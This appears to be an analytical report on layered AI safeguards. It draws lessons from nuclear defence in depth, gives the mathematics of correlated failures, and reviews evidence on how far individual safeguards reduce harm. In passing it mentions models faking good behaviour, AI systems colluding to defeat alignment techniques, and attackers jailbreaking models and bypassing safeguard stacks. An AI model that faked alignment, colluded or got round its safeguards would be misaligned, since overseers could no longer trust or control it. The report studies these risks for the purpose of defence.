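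The NRC can reject a change even when the estimated increase in risk is small. Suppose another owner wants to replace the generator's automatic starter with a written instruction to the operators, and calculates an increase of only 0.5 in a million. This is in region III, but the NRC could still refuse, because it prefers engineered systems to procedures and does not want owners to rely too heavily on procedures. Owners also have to consider the balance between layers, shared causes of failure, human error and several other aspects of defence in depth. They may use PRA results to support a claim that the layers remain in balance, but not as the only basis for it.

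If the NRC regulated AI, it would be reluctant to let a company replace an output filter with a review board, even if someone calculated that the two were equally effective.

The NRC treats the boundaries between regions as approximate and examines requests near them more closely. It also tracks the cumulative effect of changes. Otherwise an owner could make twenty changes that each added 0.9 in a million, and the total increase of 18 in a million would be well into region I.

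The guide deliberately allows only small increases in risk, because PRA results are uncertain and new safety problems keep appearing even in a mature industry. The NRC acknowledges that it could, in theory, let owners drop every measure not needed for the public's basic protection.

Industry experts broadly support the combination. Ferrante, Fleming and colleagues (2022) write in *Enhancement of the Use of Defense-in-Depth and Safety Margin for Decision-Making Purposes* that purely deterministic rules, which require a plant to cope with specified failures regardless of how likely they are, had directed resources to areas with little benefit. They think decades of risk-informed changes have since corrected this. They also give examples of accidents, such as a total loss of power, that designers had excluded from the range they planned for but that could matter more than some accidents within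 it.

The same experts say that in the early years, owners usually proposed changes whose calculated risk was far below the thresholds. Few people worried about the layers then, so the compromise was easier to apply. As owners used PRA more widely and some results came closer to the thresholds, reviewers asked more questions about defence in depth, often without clear guidance on how to answer them.

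### The 2026 rule

The NRC's newest licensing rules, Part 53, also combine the two views. They offer a voluntary licensing route for commercial reactors. The commission approved them on 25 March 2026, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), and published them five days later. The official text is in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026).

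Section 53.250 requires plants to have "appropriate defense in depth" to compensate for uncertainties in the safety analysis. These uncertainties include gaps in knowledge and modelling, and doubts about how well barriers, equipment, staff and procedures will work. This is the rationalist's reason for layers. The section also bars the safety analysis from relying exclusively on one engineered feature, human action or procedure, "no matter how robust". A structuralist would insist on this rule however good the analysis was.

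Part 53 defines defence in depth as two or more independent and redundant layers. It gives examples, such as physical barriers and emergency response, but doesn't require the same set for every reactor, so designers have more freedom to choose their layers. The rule sets no maximum, and the word "appropriate" leaves the NRC to judge when uncertainty is enough to require a third or fourth layer.

Other sections of Part 53 include numbers and fixed tests. For a set of assumed accidents, designers must show that a person at the edge of the site would receive no more than 25 rem (250 millisieverts) of radiation in any two hours. For other accidents, they must meet risk targets that the NRC finds acceptable.

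This settlement took a long time and is still changing. In 1999, the ACRS described several reforms as delayed, including one to the rule on which changes owners may make without asking the NRC. The NRC (2026) announced guidance on a risk-informed alternative to that rule's criteria in June 2026. The commission is also revising its regulations as a whole under an executive order.

### Five industries

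Other industries also combine fixed requirements with probabilities. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, a December 2025 review by Chloé Touzet and colleagues, compared five of these industries and proposed the same combination for AI.

| Industry | Fixed tests and requirements | Use of probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must survive specified accidents, such as a major pipe break, under pessimistic assumptions | Estimating core damage, releases and harm to the public |
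| Aviation | An aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the worst point of take-off | Ranking hazards by likelihood and severity |
| Cybersecurity | Analysts score known weaknesses by severity, largely ignoring likelihood | Estimating yearly losses in money |
| Finance | Banks undergo stress tests against fixed scenarios, such as a severe recession | Estimating the chance of losses above a limit |
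| US Navy submarines | Builders need verifiable evidence that the hull will stay watertight and the boat can recover from flooding | Assessing new hazards, such as lithium-ion batteries |

The comparison supports the general idea that regulators seldom rely on probabilities alone. It is weakest for cybersecurity, where a severity score helps people decide what to repair first but guarantees nothing.

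The ACRS and the submarine programme also use fixed requirements and risk estimates in opposite ways. The ACRS wanted fixed requirements where risk analysis was weak, as with smoke. The submarine programme uses probabilistic assessments mainly for new technology that has no track record, and does not accept them for certification because nobody can verify them. Nearly everything about advanced AI is new, so an AI regulator would get conflicting advice from the two. A regulator that followed the ACRS would prescribe layers, while one that followed the Navy would estimate the risk to guide the design but would not accept the estimate as proof of safety.

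Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove this. None of their five examples goes that far. A test with one failed engine shows that an aircraft can cope with that particular failure, not that it will never crash.

Touzet and colleagues concede that AI developers cannot currently provide such proofs. Fixed tests and PRA both depend on a list of what could go wrong, which nobody can complete for a general-purpose AI model. A model may also find ways around a safety rule, and nobody can safely cause a real loss of control to study it. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI systems whose safety people can verify.

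However, an AI regulator could require layers before that research is done. Part 53 bans reliance on a single safeguard without requiring proof that two will always be enough. A similar AI rule could forbid a company from basing its whole case for release on one safeguard, such as refusal training or a single set of filters.

### What reactor regulators have that AI regulators lack

Risk estimates are harder to transfer from nuclear power to AI than required layers are. Nuclear analysts can draw on records of how often equipment fails and how often accidents begin, and the NRC refers them to a database of failures with shared causes. Core damage is rare, but there are long records for the pumps, valves and generators whose failures could lead to it. AI companies can collect data on blocked requests and the successful attacks they discover, but they may never hear about the others. Attackers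 also change their methods. Touzet and colleagues point out that in cybersecurity this quickly makes models based on past data obsolete.

Reactor regulators can also compare a change with a plant that stays much the same from year to year. Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the owner starts from a PRA of the plant as built and operated, and calculates how much risk one change would add. An AI company could do something similar if it wanted to remove a filter from an existing model. Replacing the model is more like building a new reactor, and the old estimates may no longer apply. An AI regulator could still limit the added risk from changes to safeguards, but it would need to limit the total risk of each new model.

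The biggest gap may be the lack of an agreed measure of damage for AI. Core damage is a useful measure for conventional reactors because it comes before most of the serious harm they could do to the public, and engineers can estimate its frequency without predicting the weather or how many people will evacuate. The NRC uses the frequency of core damage as a stand-in for the risk of fatal cancer, and the frequency of large early releases as a stand-in for the risk of early death. It derived limits on both frequencies from safety goals under which a plant may add only 0.1% to the comparable risks people already face.

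AI has no single event like this. For biological misuse, a regulator might count the cases in which a novice obtains complete, working instructions for a weapon, but that count would not measure fraud or the risk of a model acting against its developers. A regulator would probably need several measures, each with its own limit, and governments have not yet agreed how much of any of these risks to accept.

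Even nuclear regulators lose some of this advantage when designs vary. In August 2026 the NRC was still asking for comments on *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), its draft guidance on how to measure risk under Part 53. The 1999 letter had already asked for more criteria, covering workers' health, contaminated land and total deaths. So an AI regulator can start before it finds one perfect measure, but it should expect to revise its measures as the technology changes.

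Structuralists and rationalists should disagree less about AI than they did about reactors. Both would require several layers, the structuralist regardless of the analysis and the rationalist because the analysis is so uncertain. They would disagree again when choosing an additional layer, because the rationalist would ask which uncertainty it was meant to cover and how much it would help. Nobody can yet answer those questions with much confidence for most AI safeguards, so a regulator who adopted the nuclear compromise today would have to treat much of AI risk as the ACRS treated smoke, by simply prescribing protection.

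## Do the layers fail together?

A regulator who simply prescribes several safeguards for an AI system is relying on them not to fail all at once. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". A layer's worth depends largely on whether it has the same weaknesses as the others. If every request that gets past one filter also gets past the next, the second filter adds no protection, however well it does in its own tests.

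### What separate failure rates can show

Suppose a company tests three safeguards separately and finds that each one misses 10% of dangerous requests. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1% of dangerous requests (10% × 10% × 10%). Without that assumption, the figure could be anywhere from 0% to 10%.

To see why, imagine 1,000 dangerous requests, of which each safeguard misses 100. If all three miss the same 100, then all 100 get through, and two of the safeguards are useless. If no request is among the misses of all three, nothing gets through. For $n$ safeguards with failure probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$, the limits are:

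$$\max\left(0,\ p_1 + \dots + p_n - (n-1)\right) \le P(\text{all fail}) \le \min(p_1, \dots, p_n)$$

The upper limit on the stack's failure rate is the failure rate of its best layer. The lower limit is zero unless the safeguards are very poor. If one safeguard misses 70% of requests and another misses 60%, at least 30% of requests must get past both, because the two miss rates add up to 130%.

More tests of each safeguard by itself will not narrow this range. The company has to put the same requests to all the safeguards and count the overlaps. For two safeguards, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship:

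$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\, s_1 s_2, \qquad \text{where } s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the two safeguards' failures, which is zero if they are independent, and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of those failures. If each safeguard fails 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.5, both fail 5.5% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent. The second safeguard then stops 45% of what the first one misses, instead of 90%. The correlation can also be negative, when each safeguard tends to catch what the other misses, so a well-chosen pair can fail together less often than independent safeguards would.

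### Common causes

In engineering, a common-cause failure occurs when several components fail from what the IAEA calls "shared root causes". The two relief valves on one blocked pipe were an example. Two AI filters might fail together because their developers trained them on the same examples, or because one faulty update switched both off.

The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each layer's failures come from causes that disable every layer at once, and that the remaining failures are independent. For $n$ layers that each fail with probability $Q$:

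$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta Q + \left[(1-\beta)Q\right]^n$$

If three layers each fail 10% of the time and share a tenth of their failures, this gives:

$$0.1 \times 0.1 + (0.9 \times 0.1)^3 \approx 0.011$$

The joint failure rate is about 1.1%, roughly eleven times the figure for independent layers. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, which does not depend on the number of layers. A fourth layer with the same shared weakness would lower the rate only from 1.07% to 1.01%, and no number of such layers would bring it below 1%. Halving the shared fraction would lower the rate to about 0.6%. Adding a fourth layer that also failed 10% of the time, but was immune to the shared cause, would lower the rate from 1.07% to about 0.1%.

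The model is crude because a real shared cause may disable only two of three layers. An NRC handbook therefore also lists more flexible models, such as the alpha-factor model, which uses separate figures for two, three or more components failing together. Engineers estimate these figures from failure records, or from checklists about how people design and run the equipment. AI developers have nothing like the nuclear industry's records, so any value of $\beta$ for their safeguards is mostly a guess.

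Common causes also weaken the IAEA advisers' argument that layering makes high reliability easier to test. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in a hundred tries would meet a target of one failure in a million. But if they share just 1% of their failures, the joint rate is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the target. A few hundred trials can't rule this out, because if the company runs 300 and sees no joint failure, it can be about 95% confident only that the joint rate is below 1%.

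*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, likewise argues that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when the required reliability is very high, and that subjective arguments are too weak to justify the assumption either. A modest experiment can still reveal large overlaps in failures.

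### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers once hoped to get very reliable programs by having several people write the same program separately and using the majority output. The expected benefit depended on the programs failing independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later criticized safety cases, tested this assumption in the best-known experiment on the subject, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students to each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile.

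Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. They worked from the same specification, which had been debugged partly through an earlier experiment, and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared their answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. Each case required 241 results, and a program failed the case if any of them was wrong.

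Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct answers more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases at least two programs failed together, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if the programs failed independently. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Using programs from two universities did not prevent shared faults. All the shared faults that Knight and Leveson had examined by then involved programs from both universities, and about half of all the faults they found affected two or more programs. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two possibilities. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

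Supporters of the voting method criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had studied one small program and had concluded only that voting might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI programmers, and its results support both halves of that conclusion. The same specification was given to 69 combinations of AI coding agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the programs passed the 200 tests. In a million further tests, at least two programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the wrong circle around three points. Changing the programming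 language often made no difference. Among pairs of programs in different languages where both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 per million tests for single programs to 131 for groups of three. More than two-thirds of the groups never failed. Much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for over half of all individual failures. The groups that did fail averaged more than 400 failures each, as one would expect if two of their three members had made the same mistake.

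Shared failures may become a bigger problem as AI improves. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on many pairs of AI models which found that more capable models made more correlated errors. If a company uses one model to check another, the two could therefore become less independent with each upgrade.

### Hard cases

Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may simply be harder than others, whoever tackles them. This alone can make safeguards fail together. Suppose that a fifth of dangerous requests are hard to recognise. Each of three safeguards misses half of the hard requests, at random, and none of the easy ones. Each safeguard has an overall failure rate of 10%, but the chance that all three miss a request is:

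$$0.2 \times 0.5^3 = 0.025$$

This is 2.5%, or 25 times the 0.1% that comes from multiplying the overall rates, although the safeguards have no faulty part in common.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured such overlaps in safeguards that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database. The test included 560 actions that the safeguards should have blocked. One safeguard used fixed rules to find patterns in an action's text, and the others were AI models acting as judges.

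| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Fixed rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Each of the two judges missed 59 actions, including 29 that both missed. In the beta-factor model, that would mean a shared fraction of nearly half. Yang also converts the results into an equivalent number of independent layers. When referring an action to a human does not count as stopping it, any two judges together equaled only about 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules and one judge together equaled about 1.9 to 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made little difference.

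Adding more rules to the fixed set reduced the set's misses by 20% on the same strict count, but the added rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A company that looked only at the rules' score would have thought the system had become safer.

Yang's results support mixing different kinds of safeguard, but they do not prove that rules and judges fail independently. The pairs of rules and judges failed the test of independence that Yang had specified before collecting most of the judges' answers. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every safeguard missed most cases, the failures of rules and judges were about midway between independence and complete overlap. A different kind of safeguard also has to be effective. The rules missed 53% of one set of actions that they did not cover well.

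It is unclear how much of the judges' overlap comes from hard cases and how much from shared blind spots. Yang estimates that difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of it, depending on how one measures difficulty. The cause doesn't change how much harm gets through, but it does affect the remedy. Replacing one judge with a differently trained one would do little about cases that every judge finds hard.

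### Seven alignment techniques

Nobody can run this kind of experiment on AI systems far more capable than today's. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Leonard Dung and Florian Mai instead looked for shared weaknesses by reasoning. For each of seven techniques for making a model safe through its training or design, they asked which of seven conditions could make it fail.

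The most familiar alignment technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and a variant replaces the human ratings with those of another AI that follows written principles. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model in the hope that the model will surpass it. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person picks the winner. In iterated amplification, a person divides a hard task among weaker AI systems, and a stronger system is then trained on the combined result. Representation engineering finds patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, and adjusts them. "Scientist AI" is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

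| Condition | Techniques it could defeat | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early on to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | Iterated amplification |
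| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
| Training on one narrow task causes wider bad behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI | None |

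(Iterated amplification is in the last column twice because the paper's table and text disagree about it.)

The two feedback methods and weak-to-strong generalisation share five weaknesses. All three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a large body of data, and all three depend on a human or an AI to grade its answers. A model that had already learned to fake good behaviour could earn high marks from either kind of grader. If judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, every grader will struggle, including the person who judges a debate. Experiments have also shown that training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in unrelated areas, and Dung and Mai see no reason to expect any of the three methods to prevent this.

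These three methods are also the least burdensome to use. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share fewer weaknesses with them, but Scientist AI would probably perform worse than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification requires a great deal of human labour. These burdens are also a common cause of failure, because a company under competitive pressure might reject both methods to avoid them and be left with the three whose weaknesses overlap most.

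Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on the methods that take few resources carries high risk. They still see something to gain from combining techniques, because the failures overlap only partly, and they want researchers to concentrate on techniques that fail in different ways. They most favour combining debate with representation engineering. A model that fakes good behaviour could defeat representation engineering, but debate might expose it. Representation engineering should withstand most of the conditions that threaten debate, although both could fail if good behaviour does not carry over from training.

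They also argue that a technique with unusual weaknesses can be worth more than a more reliable one with common weaknesses. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 10% of the time. If a second safeguard fails 5% of the time, and only when the first does, both fail together 5% of the time. If the second instead fails 20% of the time, but independently of the first, both fail together 2% of the time.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it is best read as a list of things to investigate. They mark whether each technique is vulnerable to each condition, but they don't say how likely the condition is or how often it would defeat the technique. Two techniques vulnerable to the same condition may not fail on the same occasion. Nobody has yet shown that debate works in leading models, let alone in combination with representation engineering. The analysis also leaves out monitoring and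 other controls on a finished model, which Dung and Mai think are promising because they are so different.

### When someone is looking for the gap

All these failure rates are averages over a set of cases, but an attacker does not pick requests at random. Suppose three safeguards are independent and only one in 1,000 kinds of dangerous request gets past them all, so the average failure rate is 0.1%. An attacker who finds that kind of request can use it every time and share it with others, so for them the failure rate is 100% until the company blocks it.

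Independence still helps, because a smaller gap usually takes longer to find, though how much longer depends on the attacker. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around a small open-weight model, using automated attackers that adapted to each safeguard. The best safeguard cut the first attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%. A second attacker succeeded 19% of the time against the same safeguard, using a thirtieth of the first one's search budget. A safeguard's failure rate is therefore specific to the attacker used in the test, and another attacker may do far better.

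They also found that combining separately measured failure rates made the whole stack look safer than it was, in every comparison precise enough to show the direction of the error. In principle, combining the rates could also overstate the risk, because an attacker who can beat each safeguard with a different request may not be able to find one request that beats them all. Measuring the stack's actual failure rate requires attacking the complete system.

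According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attempts to bypass safeguards succeed less often than they used to, but still relatively often.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends building layers on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component cannot defeat them all. For biological weapons, refusal training and an output filter both work on the text of a conversation, so the same wording might get past both. A DNA manufacturer, however, examines the sequence a customer orders.

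## Can the effect of a single safeguard be measured?

People who say that a safeguard works may mean that a test score changed (such as the share of hacking tasks a model completes), that real users can now do less with the model's help, or that expected harm fell. Expected harm is what matters for a decision about risk.

One of these quantities can change without the others. Suppose a filter makes a model useless for one step of building a weapon, so its score on a test of that step drops to zero. If beginners can find the same instructions in a textbook, they can still do as much as before. If the few who needed the model would have failed at a later step anyway, expected harm does not change either.

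### A hacking test with and without the data

The Chinese company Moonshot published an unusually clear example of a change in a test score when it released its model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Moonshot had noticed that the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training continued. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced this to security-related material in the general training data and in the reinforcement learning tasks. Moonshot removed the material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

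Moonshot then tested two versions of the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to make the program run arbitrary code. The version trained on the security material solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%.

Few safeguards have been tested with a comparison like this. Moonshot could make it because a developer can train a second version of a model without the safeguard and give both versions the same test. The 9.5-point drop is still hard to interpret because its apparent size depends on whether you count successes or failures. The released version solves about a tenth fewer tasks, but it fails twice as often, on 19% of tasks instead of 9.5%.

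The size of the gap also depends on the number of attempts. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the two scores would correspond to success rates of about 54% and 43% per attempt. With ten attempts, both versions would solve more than 99% of the tasks, and the safeguard would seem to do nothing. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gap would probably close more slowly. Anyone who reuses the figure also needs to know how many tasks the test contained. Scores of 19 and 17 out of 21 would give these percentages, so the whole effect could be a difference of two tasks, though many larger tests would also fit.

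None of this shows what a hacker can no longer do. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and the new model still outperformed its predecessor. Moonshot also said that the new model was behind proprietary models that had been public for at least three months. A hacker who can use one of those models loses nothing when Kimi's score drops. A hacker banned by the other companies may lose something, but Kimi still solves four in five of these tasks, which makes it a capable tool.

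### 153 novices in a laboratory

To find out what people can do with a model, researchers have to watch people use it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in laboratory biology. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

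For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants spent four hours a day, five days a week, on tasks modelled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus. Participants received goals but no instructions. Staff judged the samples without knowing which group each came from.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

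The AI models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without, but so few participants succeeded that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. It also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

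Computer-based tests suggest a larger benefit from AI than novices got in the laboratory. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and wrote code, and AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. In the laboratory, the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A filter that reduced novices' accuracy on the computer tasks from 17% to 5% would look very effective, but it might have changed little in the laboratory.

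Hong and colleagues used models without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally screen requests and answers. A safeguard can't remove more uplift than the model provides, so their result also limits how much uplift those filters could have removed. If novices succeed 6% of the time with or without AI, a perfect filter prevents no harm by this route, however many requests it blocks. If AI raises their success rate from 6% to 13%, a perfect filter removes that seven-percentage-point increase.

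To measure the filters directly, researchers would need another group that used the same models with the filters on, and the groups would have to be very large. If novices succeeded 13% of the time with an unprotected model and 10% with a protected one, a trial would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each participant in the 2025 trial had up to 156 hours of laboratory time, so nobody is likely to run such a trial for every new filter.

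The trial also used models from mid-2025, so it is an outdated guide to present risk. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's lower threshold for biological risk, which concerns known kinds of weapon. In November 2026 Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which concerns novel kinds. Neither judgement measures how many novices would succeed. But if uplift has grown since 2025, safeguards have more of it to remove, and the trial's finding of little uplift is a poor reason to drop them now.

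### From uplift to expected harm

Researchers still have to convert a measured uplift into an estimate of harm, as Clymer and colleagues do in their uplift model. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) does this for attacks by individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus. Righetti, also a senior author of the laboratory trial, combines six factors: the number of people with a relevant education, the share who could make the virus, the share whom the authorities would stop, the share who would try, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the deaths if it does.

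In Righetti's main scenario, AI enables an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps to plan attacks. The yearly probability of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. A safeguard that fully reversed this increase would save 12,000 lives a year on average. But Righetti's 90% range for the 1.0% figure runs from 0.15% to 13%, even though the ten-point uplift is fixed in the scenario. Much of the uncertainty must therefore come from other factors, such as how many people would try, and better laboratory trials would not remove it.

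Some researchers have instead asked experts to judge the outcome as a whole. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then asked how that estimate would change under various assumptions about AI and safeguards. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the median expert's answers.

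| Assumption | Risk of such an epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The last row combines several safeguards. AI companies keep their models' weights private and defend the models against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules, and the law requires DNA manufacturers to screen customers and orders. On these figures, the safeguards together remove 0.85 of the extra 0.95 percentage points, or about 89% of the added risk. This is only a rough guide, because the difference between two medians need not match any one expert's view of the difference. The 0.4% figure doesn't isolate the effect of jailbreak defences, since part of the reduction may come from the screening law. It also depends on how well each expert imagined the defences would work.

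The individual forecasts behind these medians vary widely. Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 experts and forecasters in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median answer was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%. Suppose two people with estimates of 0.005% and 1% agreed that a safeguard would cut the risk by two-thirds. For an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, the first would expect the safeguard to save about three lives a year, and the second about 670.

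The same 77 people had also predicted the result of the laboratory trial. Their median forecast for the group with AI was 27%, about five times the actual figure, and the virologists among them predicted 40%. After learning the result, 65 of the 77 answered the question about epidemics again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to imagine a later trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median estimate of the risk of an outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. By these estimates, a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the risk, and a safeguard that removed all of that uplift would roughly halve it. One likely reason the effect is not larger is that the question covered accidental releases as well as attacks, and a chatbot filter would not prevent a leak from a professional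 laboratory.

### What experts believe about 27 safeguards

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) covered many more safeguards in less depth. The researchers asked 76 experts how strongly they agreed that each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors such as infrastructure, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. The percentages below include experts who agreed either strongly or somewhat.

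| Measure | Agreement for CBRN risks | Range across the four kinds of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 91% | 70–91% |
| Outside audits before release | 87% | 62–87% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 84% | 51–84% |
| Selecting the training data | 71% | 41–71% |
| Making a trained model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge | 50% | 16–50% |
| Training the model to be harmless | 46% | 37–51% |

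At least 91% of the surveyed experts thought each of the 27 measures was technically feasible. About 8% of the experts worked in industry, so few of the answers came from people who would have to put the measures in place.

These percentages show how many experts agreed, not how much risk a measure removes. If every expert expected a measure to cut risk by 5%, it would get 100% agreement. A measure that half of them expected to cut risk by 80% and the rest thought useless would get only 50%, although its average expected effect would be eight times as large. The experts also rated each measure separately, so high scores for both audits and risk assessments do not show that a company with one needs the other. Uuk and colleagues did ask which combinations the experts preferred, and incident reporting, audits and pre-release risk assessments were again the most popular choices.

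The survey also assumed that each measure would be required by law, carried out well by companies and overseen by competent regulators. This may explain why incident reporting ranked first even though Ziosi and colleagues cite evidence that few reported AI incidents lead to any visible response. The experts were judging what incident reporting could achieve under these conditions, so a developer who adopts it voluntarily now should expect less.

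### Why process safeguards are harder to measure

The three most popular measures in that survey are all process safeguards. They reduce risk by changing something else, so their own effect is hard to measure. If an audit leads a company to retrain a weak filter, a later test will show that the filter improved, but not how much the audit contributed. If the company would have found the weakness anyway, the audit only led it to fix the filter sooner.

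People also rarely withhold a process safeguard for comparison. Moonshot could train its model twice, but nobody can run the same company twice, with and without a review board. Comparing different companies is a poor substitute, because careful companies probably adopt more safeguards and would have had fewer accidents anyway.

Many of these practices are meant to prevent rare events. Suppose an AI company without a certain practice has a disaster once in 50 years on average, and the practice halves this rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need roughly 2,400 years of company records with the practice and as many without it. Ten companies in each group would take about 240 years to produce these records.

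Developers of safety-critical software have faced this problem for decades. The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, mostly prescribes activities, such as reviewing the software's requirements and testing the code to a given level of thoroughness. Aviation software has an excellent safety record, but Graydon and Holloway (2015) write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that little is known about whether such standards work. They argue that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and that the experiment is unplanned if no one collects data.

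The safety record is weak evidence that software standards work, because careful developers might be more likely both to follow the standards and to build safe software. At a 2014 workshop that Graydon and Holloway organised, several participants thought the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards. Nobody has properly measured the correlation between compliance and safety either, because serious failures are too rare, standards change over the years, and assessors seem to differ in how strictly they apply them.

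It isn't clear what it should mean for a safeguard to "work". A standard might limit how uncertain people are about a system's safety, or make particular mistakes less common. It might teach good practice and keep incompetent firms out of the market. Or it might mainly let certifiers refuse approval until a developer adopts a safer design. An AI review board with that power could be bad at spotting flaws and still be useful, if engineers prepare more carefully because the board can say no. A study that counted only the flaws the board found would not measure this benefit.

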